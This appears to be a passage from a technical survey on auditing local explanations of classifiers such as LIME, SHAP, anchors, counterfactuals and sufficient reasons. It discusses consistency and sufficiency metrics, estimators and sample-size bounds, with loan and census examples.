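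Supplying the intercept helps but doesn't guarantee a consistency of 1, because LIME's approximation may miss the actual score and fall on the wrong side of the cut-off. Lundberg and Lee traced this mismatch to the settings of the regression. They found a weighting of the altered versions that makes the same kind of regression return SHAP values. It gives infinite weight to the version with every feature and the version with none, which forces the fitted model to match the classifier on both. LIME's settings are heuristic and don't force this match.

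Dasgupta and colleagues constructed an example with a classifier that checks whether two numbers have the same sign. It puts the points (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) in different classes, but LIME gave both the same explanation, with a weight of 0.44 on the second number and none on the first. This happened because LIME explained the class each point had received, and for both points a positive second number favours that class. The two regressions therefore fitted nearly the same data.

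### Deciding where feature weights apply

Dasgupta and colleagues computed only consistency for feature weights, because it is unclear which inputs the weights apply to. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a reader who sees the word "not" with a positive weight in one review may expect it to count as positive in another, where it doesn't. Until someone states whether the weights apply to the second review, that review neither confirms nor contradicts the explanation.

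*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a region around the case together with a simple classifier that is supposed to match the original there. For an anchor, the region is the set of cases that satisfy its rule, and the simple classifier gives them all the same decision. Gradients and LIME imply a linear classifier within some distance of the case, but the distance usually goes unstated. SHAP doesn't fit the definition, since neither its region nor its local classifier is clear.

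Once the provider has stated a region, the auditor can measure how often the simple classifier mispredicts the decision there. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call this the local loss. For an anchor, it is 1 minus local sufficiency. For weights, it is fairer than ordinary sufficiency, as the second bank shows. Suppose this bank approves scores of at least 0.55, which correspond to incomes of at least $35,000. It gives the applicant who earns $31,000 her score and the slope, and says that they apply to incomes from $21,000 to $41,000. The score and slope correctly predict that people in this range who earn $35,000 or more get the loan. Ordinary sufficiency would count each of those approvals against the explanation because the decision differs from hers, but the local loss is zero.

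An evaluation has to report the size of the region along with the local loss. A region that contains only the applicant has a local loss of zero but is worthless. At the other extreme, if the simple classifier matched the original everywhere, the provider could use it to make the decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore record the local mass, the share of the population in the region. They also report the share of cases whose local loss reaches a chosen threshold, because a few terrible explanations and many mediocre ones can give the same average.

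An auditor can also turn the weights into a rule. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) does this with an established procedure called the insertion test, adding features in order of importance until every case in the dataset with the same values for those features has the same prediction. The rule has a sufficiency of 1 on that dataset by construction, so the number of features it needed is the informative figure. With exact values, such as an income of $31,247, a rule may reach 1 only because no other case matches it. Grouping incomes into bands before the test makes this less likely.

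### Similar cases and counterfactuals

A bank can explain its decisions by keeping a fixed list of past applicants, called prototypes, and showing each person the most similar one. Consistency is how often people with the same prototype received the same decision. To measure sufficiency, the auditor must first decide when a prototype applies to someone other than the person who was shown it. The table gives two options that Dasgupta and colleagues discuss for prototypes, and the one they propose for counterfactuals.

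| Explanation | Applies to | Needed to check it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | everyone for whom it is the nearest prototype | distance measure, full list of prototypes | equal to consistency |
| Prototype | everyone within a fixed distance of it | distance measure, distance limit | average precision, as for anchors |
| Counterfactual | everyone closer to the explained case than the counterfactual is | distance measure, explained case | 1 if no closer counterfactual exists |

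Under the nearest-prototype definition, each person belongs to exactly one prototype, as with the leaves of a tree. But a recipient can't tell whether her prototype applies to her neighbour without seeing all the other prototypes. A fixed distance limit avoids this, but someone has to choose it. If the prototype earns $29,000 and the limit is $1,000, the explanation doesn't apply even to the applicant on $31,000 who received it. A very large limit would include people with quite different finances. The distance measure also matters, because it determines how many dollars of income count as much as one late payment. The auditor should fix the limit and the measure before computing any scores, or it will be easy to pick the version that gives the preferred result.

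If a counterfactual is the closest case with a different decision, everyone nearer to the applicant received the same decision as she did, so sufficiency is 1. At the second bank, the closest counterfactual for an income of $31,000 is $35,000, and the bank denies everyone whose income is less than $4,000 from hers. But Günther and colleagues point out that practical methods use heuristic searches, which don't guarantee the closest case. Sufficiency for counterfactuals therefore tests how well the search worked. If the search returned $38,000 instead, the region would run from $24,000 to $38,000 and include some approvals. With 200 applicants in the region and 40 of them earning at least $35,000, local sufficiency would be 0.8.

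Consistency can't detect a poor search when there are only two possible decisions. A counterfactual always gets the opposite decision from the person it is given to, so two people with the same counterfactual must have received the same decision. This no longer holds if the bank can also refer applications to a human, since an approved counterfactual could then explain either a denial or a referral. It can also fail if the bank reports only the change, such as "$4,000 more income", because the same change may lead to different decisions for different people.

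The region to check for a counterfactual is centred on the original applicant, so the auditor needs her details as well as the counterfactual. If the auditor counts both as part of the explanation, hardly any two people will share an explanation, leaving almost nothing to compare for consistency.

### Computing the decision from the explanation

Some systems produce the explanation first and compute the decision from it. Wu and colleagues built one such system, DISCRET, to predict how much a treatment would help a particular person. For a premature baby, its neural network might write a rule from conditions that are true of that baby, such as low birth weight and a teenage mother. DISCRET then runs the rule as a query on a database of past cases. Its prediction is the average outcome of the treated babies it finds minus that of the untreated ones.

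Two babies with the same rule are matched to the same records and get the same prediction, so consistency is 1 by design. Wu and colleagues sorted the numerical predictions into bands and counted those in the same band as equal. They measured a consistency of 1.00 on three of six datasets, 0.98 and 0.97 on two others, and 0.79 on satellite images from Uganda. The scores below 1 probably come from rules that occur only once, which their estimator scores as zero.

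The design doesn't guarantee sufficiency, because a baby who satisfies one rule may have received a different rule, and therefore a different prediction. Sufficiency was nearly 1 on one dataset, but 0.56 for the premature babies and 0.10 for the Uganda images. Anchors for a separate black-box model scored higher on those images, at 0.22.

The design also doesn't explain how the network chooses a rule. Suppose the bank with eight applicants had computed its decisions from its stated reasons, denying everyone labelled "low income" or "high debt" and approving everyone else. Consistency would be 1 by construction, but the two applicants with low income and low debt would still have received different reasons, and the only recorded difference between them was their postcode.

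Computing predictions from rules can also reduce accuracy. On the dataset where DISCRET did worst relative to the best black-box model, its error was 0.80, while the black-box model's was 0.11. Wu and colleagues reduced the error to 0.10 by averaging the two models' predictions, but the averaged prediction no longer depends on the rule alone, so consistency is no longer guaranteed.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) is about networks that explain each of their own predictions with a small set of features sufficient for it. If no change to the other features can alter the decision, everyone who shares the listed values gets the same decision, so consistency and sufficiency are both 1. This would be true even if the network didn't compute its decision from those features. The paper also covers a weaker, probabilistic form of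 sufficiency, which allows exceptions.

An auditor who sees only decisions and explanations can't confirm that a provider computes the decisions from the explanations. But if the provider says that it does, and that the same explanation always leads to the same decision, two cases with identical explanations and different decisions disprove the combined claim.

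## How many cases are needed for a reliable score

Dasgupta and colleagues estimated the consistency of SHAP on US census records at 0.02. Its true consistency is 1, but the estimate was low because hardly any two people in the sample had the same weights. An auditor therefore has to be able to tell whether a low estimate means that the explanations fit the decisions badly or that there are too few cases.

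### The estimator

The same procedure estimates consistency and sufficiency, starting from a random sample of n cases:

1. For each case, find the other cases in the sample to compare it with. For consistency, these are the cases that received the same explanation. For sufficiency, they are the cases its explanation applies to.
2. Score the case by the fraction of these others that received the same decision. If there are no others, score it 0.
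3. Average the scores over all n cases.

As a formula, let N_i be the size of the comparison group for case i, including case i itself, and let S_i be the number of cases in that group with the same decision as case i. The estimate is

M̂ = (1/n) Σ (S_i − 1) / (N_i − 1)

where any case with N_i = 1 contributes 0.

The procedure leaves each case out of its own comparison because a case always agrees with itself. Suppose a bank gives the reason "high debt" to equal numbers of approved and denied applicants, so the local consistency for that reason is 0.5, and the sample contains two of these applicants. Their decisions match half the time, so leaving each person out gives the correct score of 0.5 on average. Counting each person as one of their own matches would give 0.75 on average.

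If an estimator skips cases that have no other case to compare with, a provider can avoid bad scores by never repeating an explanation. Scoring these cases as zero prevents this but makes the estimate too low on average, because each case's expected contribution is its true local score multiplied by the probability that the sample contains another case to compare it with.

In the example of eight loan applications, the bank denied all three applicants who received "low income", so each agrees with the other two and scores 1. The three approved applicants who received "low debt" also score 1. Cases 6 and 7 have reasons that nobody else received, so they score 0. Estimated consistency is 6/8, or 0.75, down from 1 when each case counted as its own match. For sufficiency, each reason applies to four people, and the person it explains agrees with two of the other three. Every case scores 2/3,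 so the estimate falls from 0.75 to 0.67. Chance agreement also falls, from 0.5 to 3/7, or 0.43, because each applicant shares a decision with only three of the other seven.

A case with a unique explanation scores zero because there is no other case to compare it with, but its true local consistency could be almost anything up to 1. An auditor can therefore report a range, from the estimate to the estimate plus uniqueness. For the loans, the range is 0.75 to 1. It accounts for the missing comparisons but not for sampling error, which is considerable with eight cases.

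### How large the error can be

Dasgupta and colleagues bound the mean-squared error, which is the average squared gap between the estimate and the true score m over repeated samples:

E[(M̂ − m)²] ≤ 4/n + ( Σ p(π) e^(−(n−1)q(π)) )²

The sum runs over all explanations π, where p(π) is the share of the population that receives π and q(π) is the share that can serve as a comparison. For consistency, q(π) equals p(π). For sufficiency, q(π) is the share that π applies to, which is at least as large as p(π). The 4/n term is an upper bound on the variance, meaning how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. The sum is an upper bound on the bias, and is roughly the probability that a random case has no other case to compare with.

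Suppose a provider uses 100 explanations, all equally common. The table gives the bounds for consistency and the typical error, taken as the square root of the total.

| Cases | Variance at most | Bias at most | Typical error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.372 | 0.42 |
| 200 | 0.020 | 0.137 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| 2,000 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.04 |

With 100 cases, most of the error comes from explanations that occur only once. By 500, nearly every explanation has appeared several times, and the only remaining error comes from random variation in which cases were sampled.

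Dasgupta and colleagues also give a sample size that depends only on K, the number of different explanations. The mean-squared error is at most ε if

n ≥ K × (12/ε) × ln(3/ε)

For K = 100 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 12,000 × 3.40, or about 41,000 cases. That is about eighty times the 500 in the table, and the guarantee is much weaker, because a mean-squared error of 0.1 is a typical error of 0.32.

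The formula is cautious partly because it has to hold however common or rare each explanation is. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) works out which mix leaves the largest share of the population with explanations missing from the sample. For samples well above K, that mix is one common explanation and K − 1 equally rare ones. With 500 cases and 100 explanations, the 99 rare ones would each have a share of about 0.2 per cent. On average, about 7 per cent of the population would then have an explanation missing from the sample, compared with 0.7 per cent if all 100 were equally common.

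About 140 cases are enough for a mean-squared error of 0.1 in consistency, even for this worst mix; the formula gives 41,000 because it is very loose. Berend and Kontorovich prove that the average missing share is never more than K/(2.72n), and the same calculation limits the bias in the error bound to K/(2.72(n − 1)). Putting this limit into the bound gives the figure of 140.

For sufficiency, the variance bound can be too small. Dasgupta and colleagues derive it from the claim that replacing one case moves the estimate by at most 4/n. This is true of consistency, where a case affects only the people who share its explanation. But one person can satisfy the reasons given to many others, so replacing that person can change the sufficiency estimate by much more. Suppose a bank approves nearly everyone in a large population and gives each person a reason that is true only of that person and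 the members of one small group, which is the same for everyone. The group makes up 0.2 per cent of the population, and the bank denied half of it, so sufficiency is about 0.5. A sample of 1,000 contains about two members of the group, and nearly every score depends on them. If the bank approved both, the estimate is close to 1, and if it denied both, it is close to 0. The typical error is about 0.4, but the bound implies at most 0.15. The problem shrinks as each reason applies to more people in the sample, so the auditor should report how many comparisons the sufficiency scores rest on.

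Checking a single explanation takes more cases than estimating the overall score, because errors on individual explanations partly cancel out in the average. A standard inequality shows that about 150 people who received an explanation are enough to estimate its local consistency to within 0.1 with 90 per cent confidence. If one applicant in 100 receives that explanation, the auditor needs about 15,000 applications to find them.

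### Uniqueness as the chance of an unseen explanation

An auditor seldom knows how many explanations a provider uses or how common each one is, but can estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next case has an explanation the auditor hasn't seen. The uniqueness score, which statisticians call the Good–Turing estimator, estimates this probability.

This works because any case can be treated as if it arrived after the other n − 1. Its explanation is then new exactly when no other case in the sample has it, so the uniqueness score is the fraction of cases whose explanation would be new. On average, the score equals the missing mass for a sample of n − 1 cases, so it overstates the missing mass for the full sample by at most 1/n. In the loan example, uniqueness is 0.25, so there is roughly a one in four chance that the bank would give a ninth applicant a reason it hadn't used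 before.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean-squared error of this estimator is between 0.608/n and 0.617/n for n cases. With 500 cases, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most about 0.035. This lets the auditor estimate fairly accurately how much remains unseen without knowing anything about the unseen explanations.

The accuracy is in absolute terms. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator gets the ratio of estimated to true missing mass right for every possible population. If uniqueness is 0 in a sample of 500, few people have explanations that the sample missed, but some may. About 90 per cent of samples that size would not include a reason that the bank gives to one applicant in 5,000.

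Uniqueness also helps the auditor decide whether to collect more cases. If estimated consistency is 0.80 and uniqueness is 0.15, the true score could plausibly be as high as 0.95, and a larger sample would narrow the range. If uniqueness is 0.01, more cases will hardly change the result, and the remaining shortfall from a perfect score comes from people who received the same explanation but different decisions.

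### Explanations that never repeat

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that in some situations no number of cases is enough for a reliable score. Suppose a bank approves half of an infinite population of applicants and denies the other half. One explanation system gives every applicant a different code, so its consistency is 1. Another gives each code to exactly two applicants, one approved and one denied, so its consistency is 0.5. If each code applies only to the people who receive it, sufficiency is also 1 for the first system and 0.5 for the second.

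The probability that a finite sample contains both members of any pair is zero. Under either system, the auditor therefore sees a list with no repeated codes. The estimator returns 0 for both, and no other analysis of the list can tell the systems apart.

Real populations are finite, which helps a little. With one million applicants, a sample of 100 would contain a pair about 0.5 per cent of the time, and a sample of 1,200 would contain one about half the time. A single pair with opposite decisions would show that consistency isn't perfect, but it would be very weak evidence about whether consistency was 0.5 or 0.9.

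The auditor needs what Dasgupta and colleagues call compression, meaning that the provider uses far fewer explanations than there are cases. To test its effect, they trained a linear model on 80 per cent of 10,433 film reviews to label each review as positive or negative, and used the rest to compare four ways of highlighting words. "Top coefficient" highlights the word with the largest weight in the model, "first word" always highlights the opening word, and "all words" highlights the entire review. The table gives averages over five samples of 1,000 reviews.

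| Explanation | Consistency | Sufficiency | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top coefficient | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| First word | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| All words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first three methods rank in the order one would expect, because the top method uses the model's own weights, anchors search for a good rule from outside the model, and the opening word of a review has little to do with the verdict. But the estimates are well below the true scores. With only two possible decisions, true consistency can't be less than 0.5, so some of the shortfall for "first word" must come from opening words that occurred only once. "All words" has true scores of 1 on both measures, but its estimates are 0.

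Another experiment tested the effect of the number of explanations alone. Dasgupta and colleagues trained six decision trees on the census records, with between 64 and 2,048 leaves, and used each tree both to make the decisions and to explain them. True consistency and sufficiency were therefore 1, and the estimate fell short only when some leaves had a single case in the sample. The estimate was accurate with very few records for the smallest tree, but took 4,300 records to reach 0.9 for the largest. The simple calculation, which assumes that all 2,048 leaves are equally common, gives a similar number, about 4,700. The formula based only on the number of explanations gives about 14 million records for a typical error of 0.1.

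### What rounding does to the score

If explanations almost never repeat, the auditor can group similar ones. Dasgupta and colleagues tried this on six datasets, using SHAP to explain models that combine many small decision trees. The table shows two of the datasets, the census records and a set of chess positions that the model sorts into 17 classes.

| SHAP weights reduced to | Census consistency | Census uniqueness | Chess consistency | Chess uniqueness |
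|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Two decimal places | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| One decimal place | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Signs only | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Order of the features | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Signs of the five largest | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

The estimate rises from 0.02 to 0.95 because rounding gives more people someone to compare with. The two scores estimate different quantities, the consistency of exact SHAP weights and that of rounded ones. The true consistency of exact weights is 1, and rounding can only lower it or leave it unchanged. This is because rounding merges groups of people who had different explanations, and merged groups are never more uniform, on average, than the original groups.

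The 0.95 is therefore a score for SHAP weights cut to one decimal place, which is a different explanation system from the full weights. Uniqueness shows how far to trust this score. As with the film reviews, the uniqueness figures probably count distinct explanations, which can only overstate the share that occurs once. So, apart from sampling error, the true consistency is between about 0.95 and 1 for the shortened census explanations, and between about 0.33 and 0.35 for the chess explanations reduced to signs. More chess positions wouldn't help, because the signs alone leave out too much of what determines the class.

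The rounding method also matters. Dasgupta and colleagues use a formula that rounds down, so the applicant's weights of −0.30, −0.12 and −0.01 would become −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. Her time in the job, which barely affected her score, would appear to count half as much as her income. A weight of +0.01 would become 0.

If the bank sends applicants exact weights, a score computed on rounded weights doesn't measure the explanations they received. The bank could avoid this by sending the rounded weights instead. The auditor should also choose the rounding before computing the scores, or on a separate set of cases. Dasgupta and colleagues found that the best method differed between datasets and encourage users to experiment, but picking the highest score from six attempts on the same data would make the provider's explanations look more faithful than they are.

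Counterfactuals have the same problem. On the census records, estimated consistency was 0 for complete counterfactuals and 0.91 when the explanation listed only which features had to go up or down.

The auditor can treat two explanations as the same if they are within a chosen distance of each other, instead of rounding them. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the Good–Turing estimator in this way. The uniqueness score is then the share of cases whose explanation is not within that distance of any other. Unlike rounding, this doesn't sort people into separate groups, because one explanation can be close to two others that are far from each other. One person can therefore affect many scores, as in the example where two people determined the sufficiency estimate.

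A sample large enough for one population may be too small for another, because an explanation that is rare in one can be common in the other. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the census records in two, the standard deviations of the leading scores over five repetitions were only 0.003 for anchors and 0.006 for SHAP, so the change in ranking between the two populations is unlikely to be chance. The change still depends on the settings. SHAP values were kept to one decimal place and anchors had a required precision of 0.7, and a stricter precision requirement produces more distinct anchors.

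### Explanations that cover regions

An explanation that covers a region is easier to check in one respect, because the auditor can test it on anyone in the region, even if nobody else received it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out how many cases this takes. The auditor chooses a threshold γ for the local loss, which is how often the explanation mispredicts decisions in its own region. The explainability loss is the share of the population whose explanation reaches that threshold:

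L_γ = P( local loss at x ≥ γ )

With γ = 0.1, an explainability loss of 0.2 means that one person in five has an explanation that is wrong for at least 10 per cent of the people it covers.

The number of cases needed depends mainly on λ, the smallest local mass of any explanation. If the smallest region covers 1 per cent of the population, λ is 0.01. The auditor's estimate counts as accurate if it is within ε₂ of the correct share. The threshold γ has a tolerance of ε₁ for explanations whose local loss is very close to it.

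The simplest method is to split the sample, taking explanations to test from one part and people to test them on from the other. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that it works with a number of cases of the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

leaving out logarithmic factors. The auditor needs roughly 1/(γε₁)² people in each region, and a region with a share λ of the population contains only about λn of the n cases.

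They also prove that no cleverer method can avoid the dependence on λ. Let ε be the larger of the two tolerances. For any auditing method and almost any population with at least one continuous feature, there is a classifier and a set of explanations for which the method gives an inaccurate answer at least a third of the time if the auditor has no more than

c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

cases, where c₀ and c₁ are constants. The explanations can be as simple as anchors. For small tolerances, both bounds grow almost in proportion to 1/λ.

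A small example shows the idea of the proof. Two banks divide their applicants into many boxes and tell each person, "We approve the people in your box." Bank A denies 10 per cent of the people in half of the boxes and 30 per cent in the other half. Bank B denies 20 per cent in every box. With γ = 0.15, the explainability loss is 0.5 for Bank A and 1 for Bank B. But an auditor who sees one person from each box finds a denial rate of about 20 per cent at both banks, so the auditor can't tell them apart, even by combining results across boxes. Seeing two people from the same box helps only slightly, because the chance that both were denied is 5 per cent at Bank A and 4 per cent at Bank B.

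The full proof uses longer lists of denial rates, chosen so that the two lists have the same average, the same average square and so on, up to a high power. If every box contains fewer than a certain number of people, each pattern of decisions has the same probability under both lists, so the sample can't show which list the bank used. That number grows in proportion to 1/ε, and the smaller the boxes, the larger the sample must be before any box contains that many people.

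A later result shows that the smallest region does not always determine how many cases are needed. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) study how to estimate the average decision in each person's region, which is what an auditor of anchors needs. The number of cases depends largely on the size of the largest group of people in which nobody is in anyone else's region and every region contains both decisions. It also depends on the size of the largest group in which nobody is in anyone else's region and the members could have received any combination of decisions, given what the auditor already knows about the classifier. If both sizes are finite, the averages can be estimated, and the upper and lower bounds on the number of cases differ only by logarithmic factors.

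A few tiny regions are harmless by this standard because the estimate averages over the population. Suppose any group of more than 50 people includes someone who is in another member's region. Bressan and colleagues prove that at most 10 per cent of people then have regions that cover 0.1 per cent of the population or less. Many small, separate regions make the task hard, which supports the negative result of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg. The task can be hard even for an auditor who knows the classifier exactly, because the average decision in a region also depends on who is in it. Such an auditor would still need a sample of the population.

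### How small the regions can get

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that regions have to be extremely small when cases have many features. In their example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, where d is at least 5. A case is equally likely to be on any of the spheres, and the classifier gives points on the middle sphere a different decision from points on the other two. The explanation for a point on the outer sphere is a ball containing the point and a linear classifier that should agree with the original classifier inside the ball.

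A flat boundary can separate curved layers only over a short distance. If the ball is large, the layers bend away from the boundary and the linear classifier makes many mistakes. If the ball is small enough for the layers to look flat, it contains hardly any of the data, because the share of a sphere within a fixed angle of a point shrinks exponentially as the dimension d grows. One can prove that either the local loss (the classifier's error rate inside the ball) is at least 1/6 or the local mass (the share of the data inside the ball) is at most 3^(1−d).

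For d = 20, 3^(−19) is about one in 1.2 billion, so an auditor would need more than a billion cases to expect even one other person in the region. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate of how rare such people are, separate from the proven lower bound on auditing. With the constants from the proof, c₀ = 1/2592 and c₁ = 8, and both tolerances at 0.01, the lower bound for a λ this small is about 8 million cases. The upper bound, with γ = 0.1, is more than 10¹⁷. These bounds are much too far apart for planning an audit, but most outsiders would be unable to obtain even 8 million cases with explanations.

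The spheres are also an unusually hard case because, for d = 20, the decision changes across a gap of less than a millionth of the radius between the middle and outer spheres. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative if the classifier's slope and curvature are small enough, and that counterfactuals are informative if there is a limit on how fast its score can change. The number of features alone therefore doesn't determine how widely an explanation applies. For practical methods, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue from images instead of measuring local mass. They point out that heat maps often follow the outlines of one particular picture, and probably predict the decision for almost no other natural image.

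Anchors can be both useful and auditable for tables with few features. The census data, which has 14 features, is an example. The anchor for the 38-year-old man in farming and fishing had three conditions and applied to 1,690 test records, about a tenth of the total. A random sample of 500 would therefore contain about 50 such people. If the anchor's true precision is 0.98, an estimate from 50 people has a standard error of about 0.02, which is good enough for many purposes. An anchor with ten independent conditions, each true of half the population, would apply to only about one person in 1,000, so the auditor would need about 50,000 cases to find 50 of them.

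## Choosing how simple explanations must be

Adding conditions to an explanation can remove exceptions, but the explanation then applies to fewer people, which leaves fewer cases to check it against. Someone has to decide how long explanations may be, and that decision affects every score in an audit.

### Why longer reasons have fewer exceptions

Suppose the bank denies the applicant who earns $31,000, one of 1,000 applicants. The table shows four reasons the bank could give her, each adding to the one before. The figures are invented.

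| Reason for denial | Applies to | Denied | Local sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| income below $35,000 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 |
| … and at least one late payment | 120 | 102 | 0.85 |
| … and less than a year in the job | 20 | 17 | 0.85 |
| her entire application | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The shortest reason for denial is easy to check because 300 people satisfy it, but 90 of them got the loan. Adding late payments to the reason removes 80 per cent of these exceptions but only about half of the denials, so sufficiency rises. Adding time in the job removes exceptions and denials in equal proportion, so the reason becomes longer and covers far fewer people without becoming more accurate.

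Adding a condition to a reason can lower its sufficiency if most of the people the condition excludes got the same decision as the person whose decision is being explained. But if the limit is "at most three conditions" rather than "exactly three", raising it can't make the best available reason worse, because the shorter reasons remain available.

Image classifiers show a similar pattern. In the experiments in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), explanations that named one or two concepts tended to cover more images than those that named three or more.

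### What a stricter threshold does to anchors

With anchors, the user sets a minimum precision and the search adds conditions until a rule reaches it. As Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) note in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, nothing limits the rule's length, since a rule that lists every feature has a precision of 1.

Dasgupta and colleagues produced two anchors for the 38-year-old man in farming and fishing, one with a minimum precision of 0.5 and one with 0.95.

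| Minimum precision | Received this anchor | Anchor applies to | Of these, in lower bracket | Local sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,364 | 7,438 | 7,049 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 53 | 1,690 | 1,655 | 0.98 |

The stricter threshold cut the share of exceptions from about 5 per cent to 2 per cent, but the anchor applied to 77 per cent fewer people, and 98 per cent fewer received it as their explanation. The second drop was larger because a strict search produces many different anchors, so most people who fit this anchor received a different one. In a random sample of 500 records, about 70 other people would share the looser anchor, compared with only one or two for the stricter one. Local consistency was 1 for both, but an auditor would have almost nobody on whom to check the stricter anchor.

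The looser anchor was much more precise than required, probably because the classifier puts most people in the lower bracket, so even a rough rule for that bracket is usually right. A threshold of 0.5 could allow many more exceptions for someone in the upper bracket.

Dasgupta and colleagues also varied the threshold on six datasets. As it increased, sufficiency and uniqueness rose but estimated consistency fell. The estimate probably fell mainly because more anchors occurred only once and therefore scored zero, so the drop doesn't mean that stricter anchors are less faithful.

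### Guaranteeing the decision for every possible input

A logical sufficient reason is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. Researchers also call it an abductive explanation or a prime implicant. If S is the set of features it lists and x_S their values in case x, then

f(z) = f(x) for every possible input z with z_S = x_S

and dropping any feature from S would break the guarantee. Consistency and sufficiency are therefore both 1 in any population.

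A reason with no superfluous parts isn't necessarily the shortest one. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) makes this distinction formally. Suppose a bank approves anyone with a guarantor, and also anyone with both high income and low debt. For an applicant with all three, "high income and low debt" has no superfluous parts, but "has a guarantor" is shorter.

To find a logical reason, one can start with the whole application and try dropping each fact in turn, keeping only those the guarantee needs. This takes one check per feature, so the running time depends mainly on how hard each check is. Checks are fast for decision trees, and *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) gives a polynomial-time method. Dropping facts is useful even when a tree already supplies a path for each case, because a path can contain any number of redundant conditions, as *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence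 for Decision Trees* (2025) notes. If a tree tests for late payments first but approves high earners on both branches, "no late payments and high income" can be shortened to "high income".

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports that each check is an NP-complete problem for neural networks, so no known method is fast in every case. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) made progress on medium and large networks by discarding irrelevant features without choosing an order in which to test them. Its explanations were shorter and faster to compute than those of an earlier method, VERIX+.

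### Accepting exceptions to get a shorter reason

A provider can also fix the length and look for the reason with the fewest exceptions. Koriche and colleagues write this as

minimise P( f(z) ≠ f(x), given that z_S = x_S ), with at most k features in S

If z is drawn from the real population, the provider should minimise 1 minus local sufficiency. In one example, six conditions, including citizenship and the age of the account, are needed to guarantee that a bank will approve an applicant. With only two conditions (k = 2), the reason becomes an income of at least $65,000 and debt payments of at most 30 per cent of income, and the bank denies 2 per cent of the people who meet both. Alternatively, the provider can fix the tolerable share of exceptions and look for the shortest reason that meets it.

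Dropping the guarantee makes the reasons shorter but doesn't make the best one easier to find. A single counterexample disproves a guarantee, whereas checking a probability requires counting how many inputs lead to each decision. Koriche and colleagues list results showing that, unless P = NP, no efficient method for either neural networks or decision trees is certain to find a reason much shorter than the full list of features.

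Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, avoid part of this cost by optimising something else. They fix the length and choose the facts that give the highest average score among people who match them, according to a statistical model of the population. Let a be this average, T the score needed for approval, U the highest score that anyone who matches could have, and p the share of them the bank approves. Those it denies score less than T and the others at most U, so

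a ≤ T(1 − p) + Up, and therefore p ≥ (a − T) / (U − T)

With a cut-off of 0.5, an average of 0.80 and a maximum of 0.95, the bank must approve at least two-thirds of them.

A higher average score doesn't always mean higher sufficiency. Suppose everyone who matches one reason scores 0.55, while 70 per cent of those who match a second reason score 0.95 and the rest score 0.10. The second reason has the higher average, 0.695, but its sufficiency is only 0.7, compared with 1 for the first. An auditor should therefore compute sufficiency separately.

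Wang and colleagues compared the lengths of several kinds of explanation on the census data. They cut the data to 11 features so they could find the shortest logical reasons by brute force. The last column, which corresponds to sufficiency, gives the probability of the same decision under their model of the population.

| Explanation | Average number of features | Probability of same decision |
|---|---|---|
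| Logical reason | 4.3 | 1.00 |
| Probabilistic, at most 1 feature | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Probabilistic, at most 2 features | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| Probabilistic, at most 3 features | 3.0 | 0.98 |
| Anchor | 2.0 | 0.98 |

Giving up certainty roughly halved the length of the explanations. Some explanations were worse than the averages suggest, especially those with one feature, where the standard deviation was 0.19. Anchors did slightly better than Wang and colleagues' method at the same length, but much worse on images of handwritten 3s and 5s. On those images, anchors with a required precision of 0.95 reached only 0.66, while Wang and colleagues' explanations reached 0.86 with the same number of pixels and 0.99 with ten. The anchors software tests its rules on artificially altered images, which may not look much like real digits.

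### Rules with no exceptions in the data

In *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023) require that a rule have no exceptions in the dataset. One of their sample rules is that a credit model predicted default for all 500 people with less than five years of credit history. They call such rules globally consistent, but this property is a sufficiency of 1 on the dataset, not consistency as Dasgupta and colleagues define it. They prefer the word "summary" to "explanation" because the rule would be true even if the model ignored credit history.

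To find the shortest such rule, the method starts with everyone who got the opposite decision. Each condition that is true of the applicant excludes some of these people, and the method searches for the fewest conditions that together exclude them all. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard but often manageable in practice. The method then loosens the thresholds, for example by raising an income limit from $31,000 to $35,000, so that the rule covers as many people as possible without including anyone who got the opposite decision.

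In the 2019 version of the paper, Rudin and Shaposhnik tested the method with several kinds of model on 9,871 home-equity credit applications released by the credit-scoring company FICO. The rules had 2.14 conditions on average, and 95 per cent had three or fewer. Each rule took less than 30 seconds to find. A rule applied to 1,020 people on average, but one rule in ten applied to 29 or fewer and one in twenty to 13 or fewer.

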